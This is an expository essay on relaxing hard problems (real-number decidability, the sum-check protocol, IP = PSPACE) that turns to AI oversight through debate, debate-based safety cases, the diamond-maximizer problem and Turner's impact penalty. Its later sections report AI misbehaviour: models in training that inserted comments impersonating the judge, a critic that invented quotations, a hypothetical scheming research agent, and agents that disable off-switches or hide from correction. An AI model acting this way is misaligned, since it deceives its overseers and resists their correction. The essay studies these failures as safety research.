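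Pitt and Valiant point out that we can also enlarge the set of hidden rules. Three-term DNF formulas aren't learnable on their own, but the class that contains both them and the three-literal CNF formulas is, so the more general learning problem is easier. This doesn't contradict the logical point that a general solution covers its special cases, because the learner must handle more hidden rules but is also allowed a wider range of answers. A CNF answer still predicts labels well, but it won't satisfy someone who wanted three short lists to read.

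### Whole numbers and real numbers

In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has an integer solution. But if the unknowns may be any real numbers, an algorithm can decide whether a solution exists. Alfred Tarski published one in 1948.

The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 shows how different the two problems can be. In the real numbers, we can set x to the cube root of 42 and y and z to zero. In the integers, nobody knew a solution until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one by a huge computer search. Each of its three numbers has 17 digits.

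Tarski's algorithm removes the unknowns one at a time. For example, some real x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0 exactly when b² − 4c is at least 0, a condition that doesn't contain x. Tarski showed that we can make this kind of replacement in any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. Repeating it leaves only arithmetic to check. The same step fails with integers because b² − 4c must be a perfect square, and expressing that condition introduces a new unknown, an integer k with k² = b² − 4c.

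Because allowing real solutions relaxes the problem, the algorithm can rule out integer solutions but can't confirm them. For example, x² + y² + 1 = 0 has no real solution, so it has no integer solution either. An equation that does have a real solution may or may not have an integer one. Enlarging the space further does not always help. If we also allow statements that use the sine function, the problem becomes undecidable again. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer, such statements can pick out the integers and so express the original problem.

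### Turning formulas into polynomials

A weak computer can check the work of a powerful, untrusted one if it first turns a question about logic into a question about polynomials. In an interactive proof, the powerful computer (the prover) exchanges messages with the weak one (the verifier), which is limited to polynomial time but can choose numbers at random. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

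Suppose the prover claims to know how many true-or-false assignments satisfy a formula with 100 variables. The verifier can't try all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. It could ask the prover to split the total into a count for assignments where the first variable is false and a count for those where it is true, check that the two add up, and then repeat this with one of the two counts, chosen at random, until every variable is set. But when the total is false, only one of the two counts has to be false. If the prover lies about a single assignment, the verifier must choose the false count at all 100 splits to catch the lie, which happens about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

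Arithmetization makes a lie much harder to hide. It replaces "false" with 0, "true" with 1, "not x" with 1 − x, and "x and y" with xy. Then "x or y", which means that x and y are not both false, becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), or x + y − xy. This polynomial takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 1 on the four assignments, and the sum of these values, 3, is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula.

The polynomial also has values at points where the formula is undefined. At x = 5 and y = 0, for instance, it equals 5. The verifier can therefore ask the prover about many more points than 0 and 1. To keep the numbers from growing too large, both parties work with remainders after division by a prime p. For a formula with n variables, they choose p greater than 2ⁿ so that no two possible totals have the same remainder.

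Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* sets out the resulting procedure, the sum-check protocol, round by round. For "x or y" it goes as follows.

1. The prover claims that the total is 3. It adds up the polynomial over y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x as an unknown X. This gives X + (X + 1 − X), so its first message is X + 1.
2. The verifier puts 0 and 1 into this message and gets 1 and 2, which add up to 3 as claimed. It then picks a random number for x, say 5. The message equals 6 there, so the prover must now show that the polynomial with x = 5 adds up to 6 over y = 0 and y = 1.
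3. The prover sends the polynomial with x = 5 and y left as an unknown Y, which is 5 − 4Y. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3, where the message equals −7. It then computes x + y − xy for itself at x = 5 and y = 3. The result is also −7, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 4. It can't send X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 3, so it must send something else, such as 2X + 1, whose values are 1 and 3. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and these two meet only at X = 0. If the verifier picks any other number, the prover has a new false claim to defend. At x = 5, for example, it must claim that the sum is 11 when the correct sum is 6. Unless the verifier happens to pick a meeting point in some round, the prover's claims stay false until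 the last step, where the verifier computes the value itself and finds that it doesn't match.

Longer formulas produce curves instead of lines, but the same reasoning works because a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d has at most d roots, as Katz states in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications*. The difference between the false message and the correct one is such a polynomial, so the two messages agree at no more than d of the p possible points. The prover's chance of escaping detection is therefore at most d/p in each round and at most nd/p over n rounds. With 100 variables and degree 300, that is less than one in 10²⁵.

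The same technique works on problems well beyond counting. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. One of these problems, to which all the others reduce, is deciding whether a statement like "for every x there is a y such that for every z…" is true, where each variable is true or false. Boston University's *Lecture Notes 22* converts the statement into arithmetic by replacing "for every" with a product over 0 and 1 and "there is" with a sum. The statement is true exactly when the result isn't zero.

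Each product can double the polynomial's degree, and after many doublings the prover's messages would be too long for the verifier to read. A standard fix is to keep replacing x² with x, which lowers the degree. The total stays the same because x² and x are equal at 0 and 1. The prover and verifier check each replacement with an extra round.

This gives every problem in PSPACE an interactive proof. Conversely, a computer with that much memory can work through all possible exchanges one after another and calculate the best prover's chance of success, so no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. Lecture notes from the National University of Singapore credit it to Lund and colleagues and to Shamir, and call it a landmark of theoretical computer science. The result later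 influenced proposals for humans to oversee AI through debate between AI systems.

The protocol depends on having a precise formula, because in the last step the verifier needs the whole formula to compute the polynomial's value without help. Even an honest prover may also have to add up exponentially many terms.

### When the answer does not convert back

A formula that is correct for almost the whole family can still be wrong for the case that mattered. Conrad gives the example of the integral of x·sin(tx)/(1 + x²) over all real x, which equals πe^(−t) for every positive t. Setting t = 0 in this formula, as we did with sin(x)/x, gives π. But at t = 0 the function is zero everywhere, so its integral is 0.

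Pitt and Valiant describe a similar failure in learning. The learner has to find a rule such as "an animal is an elephant if it has at least five of these twelve features", working out which features belong on the list and how many are needed. If the learner may give each feature any real number as a weight, it can find an accurate rule in polynomial time. If every weight must be 0 or 1, so that a feature either counts or doesn't, the problem is intractable under the same assumption as before. Real weights are enough to predict labels, but we can't tell from a weight of 0.4 whether a feature belongs on the list.

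Fractions can be even less helpful in optimization. Suppose a host has 100 acquaintances, every two of whom have quarrelled, and wants to invite as many as possible without inviting two who have quarrelled. The host can invite only one person. To express this problem mathematically, we give each person a variable that is 1 if they are invited and 0 if not, and require that any two variables add up to at most 1. If we allow fractions, this becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The optimum sets every variable to ½, for a total of 50 guests. Rounding then invites either everyone or no one, depending on whether we round ½ up or down.

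If the host instead tries to leave out as few people as possible, the two variables for each quarrelling pair must now add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Leaving out everyone whose variable is at least ½ is therefore guaranteed to separate every pair, whatever the pattern of quarrels, and the number of people left out is at most twice the fractional total. In this case, the host leaves out all 100 people and has no guests, even though 100 is only about 1% more than the 99 who had to be left out.

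## Recasting human oversight as a proof system

Suppose an AI system rewrites a large part of a company's software, and an engineer has an afternoon to decide whether to accept the changes. Whether she can check them depends on the code, on what she knows and on how well the system explains its work, so we can learn little about anyone else from her case.

A more general question is which problems a limited verifier can settle by listening to powerful provers that it doesn't trust. This covers every engineer and every piece of work, and it sounds much harder. But complexity theorists had studied versions of it for decades, so there were tools for it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, applied those tools to human oversight. They proposed training AI systems on a game with four steps:

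1. Two AI debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most true and useful things.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training pushes both debaters to win more often.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever would hurt the other's case. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't evaluate a champion's opening move, but can count the score after two champions have played the game out.

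All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question. Their proofs concern an idealized version of the game.

### What debate can decide in theory

The proof system replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Alone, the judge can settle only questions it can solve in that time. With one prover, it can also settle questions whose answers come with evidence that is quick to check. For example, a prover can show that a network has a valid three-colouring by presenting one. With two opposed provers, the judge can settle whether Alice has a move that works against every reply from Bob, and each further turn allows a more complex question.

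If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. Like the proof that IP = PSPACE, the proof starts from a statement built from "for every" and "there is", but it is much shorter. Alice chooses the values for "there is", Bob chooses those for "for every", and the judge checks the formula that remains. If the statement is true, Alice can keep it true whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can keep it false whatever Alice does.

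Irving and colleagues illustrate the power of this with the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. The correct counts are 15 and 10, so to reach 26 she has to lie about at least one half, and Bob points to it. She then splits that half again. After at most seven splits she is defending a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge needs to check only that number. For primes up to 2ⁿ, about n splits are enough.

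With only one prover, this kind of splitting failed because the verifier had to guess which count was false. The sum-check protocol solved this with polynomials, and debate solves it with an opponent who knows which count is false. Debate is better suited to human oversight because it doesn't need a formula for human judgement, which nobody has, and because the judge only has to answer an easy question at the end.

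The judge may not need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the work of oversight by the number of bits of the transcript that the judge must read. For every problem in PSPACE, a number proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of bits.

These results rest on strong assumptions:

- The debaters play optimally, however much computation that takes.
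- Training actually produces debaters who play this way.
- The judge is always right about the simple claim at the end, and no rhetoric can change that.
- The question breaks down into claims that the judge can settle.

Irving and colleagues described their complexity results only as analogies. In their one experiment, a simple image classifier judged handwritten digits while debaters revealed a few pixels each. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four.

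### Errors that neither debater can find

The assumption of unlimited computation turned out to matter a lot. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers found rules that stopped most of them. For example, if a debater exploited an ambiguous phrase, the opponent could ask a copy of that debater, saved when it made the statement, what the phrase meant. But the researchers had no remedy for "obfuscated arguments", which contain an error that neither debater can find.

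For a small example, suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she argues that nothing from 2 to 5 divides 91 and nothing from 6 to 9 does either. Bob can tell that at least one of these claims is false without finding a factor. By a theorem of Fermat, dividing 2^(p−1) by an odd prime p leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64. In this case he can also quickly find that 7 divides 91, so he challenges the second claim.

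A computer can still quickly run a test of this kind on a 600-digit product of two large primes, but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds the factors. Bob knows that Alice's argument contains an error but doesn't know which half it is in. If he guesses, he must guess right about a thousand times in a row to reach it. Meanwhile, the judge sees Alice defend one true claim after another.

Changing who wins in such cases doesn't help. If Bob loses whenever he can't find the error, Alice can win with a false argument, but if he can win by insisting that there is an error somewhere, he can defeat any long argument, including a correct one. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. Unlike claims that amount to factoring a large number, which a judge might learn to distrust, these arguments had no obvious distinguishing mark.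 To build one, a debater chooses a substantial subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support anything.

The theorem made the problem easier by assuming unlimited computation, and its solution doesn't carry over to debaters whose computation is limited. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument whose steps people can follow, even if the whole argument was far too long to write out. They concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions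 have no argument of either kind.

### Repairs that narrow the problem

Later work recovered guarantees for debaters with limited computation, but only for some of the questions that the original theorem covered. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. Their protocols also handle AI systems that behave randomly, which the original method for checking a long simulation did not. However, a debater must write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. For the engineer's software, this would mean documentation that explains every piece of code and answers every plausible criticism in advance. The judge would have to check very little of it, but producing it could be impractical.

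In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to keep the advantage of following only one line of argument. In their protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim, and each combination of them, is true; he no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges the claim that remains at the end. Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she got it wrong.

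Suppose Alice falsely claims that a huge number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, but neither she nor Bob, the other debater, knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim and calls 90% too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. Calling it too high does no better, and she could profit only if she knew which subclaim was false.

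But a dishonest Bob can do the same to a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can give each a probability of 90%, which is off by only 10 percentage points, and still declare the conclusion false. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that small errors in the subclaims have small effects on the conclusion. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related.

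When a conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence can have a much better (lower) ρ. Suppose the conclusion is that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do. To overturn it, at least 10 of those 40 must be wrong. If we choose 10 of them at random to be wrong, each has a 25% chance of being chosen and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 600 studies in the same proportions.

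The protocol guarantees two things. An honest prover with a stable argument, whose subclaims it can answer, can secure a minimum expected reward against any estimator. For any dishonest prover, even one whose argument is obfuscated or unstable, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low using only a limited multiple of the prover's computation. The protocol rejects a true answer if it has only unstable arguments, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

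Together these imply that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can, the prover is wrong on fewer than a fraction 5ε of questions. The conditions can be demanding. With ρ = 4, three levels of subclaims and ε = 1%, guaranteeing an error rate below 5% requires that stable arguments be missing for at most about one question in 25,600. The limit on the estimator's computation also grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a step, so steps must be small.

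The correct condition was hard to find. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. A revision dated July 2026 instead uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately, as above.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) improved the result for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or chooses a subclaim at random for the next round. In the example of the 60 studies, if Alice's conclusion is false, at least 10 of the 40 studies she relies on must fail to support it, so a random choice among the 40 finds a false claim at least a quarter of the time. For other kinds of argument, Bob can calculate suitable probabilities for choosing each subclaim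 by solving a linear program.

With three levels and ρ at most 4, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, and about 300 debates catch it 99% of the time. If each claim rested on 99 others, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims. Bob only has to know how the argument fits together, not which subclaims are false.

This guarantee holds in the worst case, for each question, whereas the 2025 guarantee held on average over questions. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, the estimator's winning strategy could depend on the prover's in a complicated way, which makes it harder to train.

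Narrowing the class of arguments therefore made a stricter requirement achievable within that class. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol limited to asking the human judge questions can do substantially better. With d levels, the number of questions must grow in proportion to ρᵈ. The proof that IP = PSPACE avoids such limits by using the formula itself, but doing the same here would require being able to "read the code" of human judgement.

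These results may solve the problem Barnes and Christiano raised, depending on how many important arguments are stable. Mathematical proofs usually aren't, since one bad step can ruin them, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters submit proofs to a proof assistant. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's post announcing the 2025 protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She and Christiano had already thought we could trust robust arguments.

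### Experiments with human and model judges

None of these theorems shows that real judges decide better after a debate. In early experiments, debate helped mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so it may have helped simply by showing the judge quotations from that text.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected decisions from 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments that few of the participants knew well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false. Neither side had a hidden text, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

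Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the two statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. A weighted vote among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The gains from debate are real, but individual judges were still often wrong, and guessing would be right half the time. On a different question about the same topic, the increase from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant.

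Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These results matter because human time is scarce, so developers would probably use models to judge most debates during training.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation of when debate helps AI judges. In their experiments, a strong model proposed solutions to programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the proposer for three of five pairs of models, and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers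 and the judge checked the criticism rather than just summarizing it. This rule is plausible but not established, since they tested only five pairs.

Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the theory, debate becomes more powerful with more turns, but here the judge got nearly all of the benefit from a single critique. The judge could see the whole problem and answer, which someone overseeing months of work by an AI system could not, so these tasks may not test the theory's main promise.

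### When debaters train against the judge

Training is a harder test because models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw only the solution in one version and also saw a critique of it in the other. The model being trained wrote the critique too, and was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

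Without a critic, the model's rewards rose while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but it also kept accuracy near that peak, which is more useful because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

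But the critic also learned to deceive. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first debater reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although rebuttals had added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge in training unless developers restrict them. So lying isn't reliably harder than refuting a lie, at least with current models as judges.

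Results for prover–estimator debate are less encouraging. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models to play it and found that the models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Proving that an equilibrium rewards honesty doesn't show that ordinary training will reach that equilibrium.

### What a safety case would still need

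A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what one would look like for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. Their argument has four claims:

1. Training has produced an agent that plays the debate game close to optimally.
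2. An agent that plays close to optimally gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low after deployment.
4. Rare errors can't add up to a disaster.

For the claim about training, researchers can prove that good strategies exist which need only realistic amounts of computation, but they can't yet show that training finds them. An agent might avoid trying certain strategies, such as a strong counterargument it doesn't want people to know about, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule this out with confidence and call it a major gap.

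The claim about wrong answers depends most on complexity theory. Imagine a process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about the end of every branch. Nobody could run it, but a proof could show that debate approximates its results. That proof wouldn't show that the process itself finds the truth. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over many debates, but shared biases won't. Some of what an expert knows also comes from long experience and may have no step-by-step argument behind it. The approximation also requires stability. Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to support that assumption, so they left the evidence for it blank.

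To keep the error rate low after deployment, the company would continue debate training on the agent's actual work. It would also run the agent in an isolated datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then reset everything except the agent's research report. These precautions matter because the theory limits only how often the agent errs, not which errors it makes. An agent that is right in 99.9% of 10,000 decisions still gets ten wrong, and Buhl and colleagues assume that a scheming agent would choose the ten that do the most damage.

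## Solving the problem first without practical limits

The first debate theorem assumed that debaters had unlimited computation, and its guarantee failed when they didn't. Some researchers nevertheless make this assumption on purpose to simplify their problem. They look for a program that would solve it on an impossibly large computer, and deal with the program's computing requirements later.

The standard example is chess. In 1950, in the first paper on computer chess, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly. It follows every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game. There are finitely many sequences, because the game is a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backwards from the final positions. A player has a winning position if some move leaves the opponent in a losing one, and a losing position if every move leaves the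 opponent in a winning one. Any other position is a draw. When the program reaches the opening position, it has found the best first move.

Nobody will ever run this program, because if each position offers about 30 moves, there are about 10¹¹⁸ ways for the two players to make 40 moves each. Shannon therefore turned to shortcuts, such as searching a smaller tree and judging the positions at its ends by counting pieces. In 1997, 47 years later, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. This took new ideas as well as faster hardware. One of them was alpha–beta pruning, in which the program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined. This gives the same answer as a full search with much less work.

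*Unbounded analysis*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, contrasts Shannon with Edgar Allan Poe, who wrote an essay about a supposed chess-playing machine called the Mechanical Turk. Poe correctly argued that a person was hiding inside, but he also thought he could prove that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows from the last, whereas nothing in a chess position determines the opponent's next move. Shannon's program doesn't have to predict that move because it works out a reply to every possible one, an idea Poe didn't have and that a bigger machine would not have given him.

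Any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one. So if we can't describe a program even for the unlimited computer, the obstacle isn't limited computing power. According to *unbounded analysis*, we are confused about what work the program has to do. But sometimes we can't describe a program because none exists. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has an integer solution, however long it runs, and mathematicians understand exactly why.

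We can also easily believe that we have an unbounded solution when we don't. A philosopher might say that the perfect chess program picks the move with the most "ideal goodness", and give this quantity a Greek letter. Trying to write the program, even one that no computer could run, would reveal that the philosopher hasn't specified how to compute this quantity.

A real solution can still be useless if it assumes away the difficulty. For example, an agent deciding whether to build a successor could, with unlimited computing power, simulate the successor exactly and look at the outcome. But the agent would then have to be larger than its successor, so each generation would be smaller than the one before. The page's advice is to turn this defect into a new requirement, in this case that the agent approve its successor without knowing exactly what it will do. The Löbian obstacle arises from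 that requirement.

### A goal made of carbon

*Unbounded analysis* holds that nobody knows how to write a program that would be a well-behaved AI, even if it ran on an unlimited computer. One reason is that nobody can write down what people value. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, avoided this difficulty by posing the problem of specifying a program that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large but finite computer. Diamond has a simple physical definition as carbon atoms, each bonded to four others.

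The problem is still hard, as we can see by trying to solve it with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's complete description of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions affect what it observes, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, a number that arrives through an input channel. If we connect this channel to a diamond detector, AIXI will maximize the detector's reading, and the surest way to do that may be to take over the detector.

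Defining the goal in terms of the world itself is hard because AIXI's hypotheses describe the world in different ways. One might contain carbon atoms, another only quantum fields, and a third only a rule for predicting the next camera image. We would need a procedure that finds the diamond in all of them. Because Hutter specified AIXI completely, its critics could say exactly where it goes wrong. *unbounded analysis* considers this a watershed for the field.

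One suggestion is for physicists to write the model of the world by hand and use known facts, such as roughly how much of some material lies in a given region, to pick out our universe. This would take an enormous amount of work and might require physics that nobody has yet. Another suggestion is to train an agent so that some of its motives concern diamonds. A critic replied that the agent would also have many other motives, and that nothing showed it would settle on maximizing diamond when it reflected on them. Making a decent amount of diamond while spending most resources on something else would be progress, but it wouldn't solve the problem of maximizing diamond.

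How much a solution to the diamond problem would help with alignment depends on which part of alignment is hard. One alignment researcher has guessed that half or more of the problem is getting an AI to care about any demanding goal in the real world. If that's right, replacing human values with diamond removes the ethical disputes but leaves most of the work. A solution would help less if the hard part is saying what people want, because the diamond problem leaves that out.

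### An equation for side effects

In 2018 Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was trying to define what it means for an AI to have an impact on the world. He wanted to penalize side effects that designers hadn't thought to forbid. A robot that fetches coffee shouldn't smash a vase on the way, but nobody can list everything it should leave alone.

Turner had recently published an argument that the problem had no clean solution. Even with a magical function that lists every side effect, the designers must still decide which ones to blame on the AI. If every broken vase counts against the AI, it will try to stop people from breaking vases. If only the breakages that are its fault count, it has a reason to blackmail people into breaking vases in ways that technically aren't its fault.

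After an hour at a whiteboard, he had learned only that he didn't know what "impact" meant. By his own account, he then thought of Shannon and Hutter and started assuming away practical limits. Neither unlimited computing power nor a perfect model of the world helped. Then he supposed that someone had written down a function for exactly how good each outcome is for people, and the answer became almost obvious. An action does harm if it reduces how much of this value the agent could still achieve. Since nobody has such a function, he dropped the assumption and asked what would happen if the agent avoided changing its ability to achieve any goal at all.

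The assumption that helped was about knowledge rather than computing power. Turner has also admitted to tidying up the story. The resulting equation confused him at first, and he needed weeks to get a sense of why it seemed to work.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the equation. The agent has a main reward R, which may be wrong, and a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty adds up the changes over all n auxiliary goals:

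penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅) and λ determines how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a crate blocks a robot's path, and the robot has two auxiliary goals with values of 10 and 6 if it does nothing. Shoving the crate into a corner, where it will be stuck permanently, lowers these to 5 and 3. The penalty is 5 + 3 = 8, which is divided by a scale of 16 and multiplied by λ = 0.67, so the robot's reward falls by about 0.34. Pushing the crate aside changes the values to 9.5 and 6.2. The penalty is then 0.7, and the reward falls by only about 0.03. If both routes earn the same reward before the penalty, the robot will push the crate aside, even though nobody gave it a rule about crates.

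The rise from 6 to 6.2 also counts against the robot, even though we don't usually mind if it gets better at things. Suppose engineers are about to switch the robot off to correct its reward. Hiding from them would leave it better able to achieve almost any goal than being off would, so a penalty for decreases alone would not discourage hiding.

The choice of baseline also matters. Comparing the world with its starting state would penalize the robot for the movement of a clock's hands. If we instead compared the world with one in which the robot had never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

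Even this can miss delayed effects. For example, the robot might be off for good unless it disables an off-switch within two steps, and its one auxiliary goal might give a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, Turner and colleagues' formulas give disabling the switch a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250 and doing nothing a value of γ/(1 − γ) = 249. The penalty is only 1 because a robot that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step. To fix this, they use a model to look further ahead, comparing "disable the switch, then wait" with "wait throughout". The penalty is then large because the robot is still on at the end of the first plan but off at the end of the second.

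Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid environments. In four of them the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it earned 1 for rescuing a vase. If the agent caused a particular side effect, such as trapping a crate or bumping into a person, the researchers subtracted 2 from its score without telling it. They averaged performance over 50 trials and by default used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. An agent that learned by trial and error, without a model for looking ahead, failed the off-switch test for the reason above.

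The agent started to cause side effects in the crate environment when λ was small, and it never finished a task by reaching the goal square when λ was above 1. Finishing ended the episode, and with it the agent's ability to achieve anything else, so the penalty equalled the whole scale and the net reward was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

The most surprising result was that five random auxiliary goals were enough. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't have side effects". Apparently these abilities are correlated, at least in these tiny worlds, so preserving the ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals also preserves the ability to achieve the one the designers meant.

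*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules and a small disturbance can spread. It noted that Turner's method needed more research before it could be applied to large, changing environments like these. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then ran the method on four SafeLife tasks. With just one random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

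More than a year after his hour at the whiteboard, Turner wrote that the method had loopholes, but they weren't obvious and shouldn't have made him start over. Its penalty is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts it to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary values with overseers' scores and adjusting λ automatically.

### A smaller problem that worked better

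Turner's method relies on links between seemingly unrelated goals, and he didn't understand why those links existed. For example, buying a lot of red dice helps someone who collects dice but leaves less money for becoming a great juggler. A closely related puzzle is instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same means, such as gaining resources or staying switched on, to be useful for very different goals.

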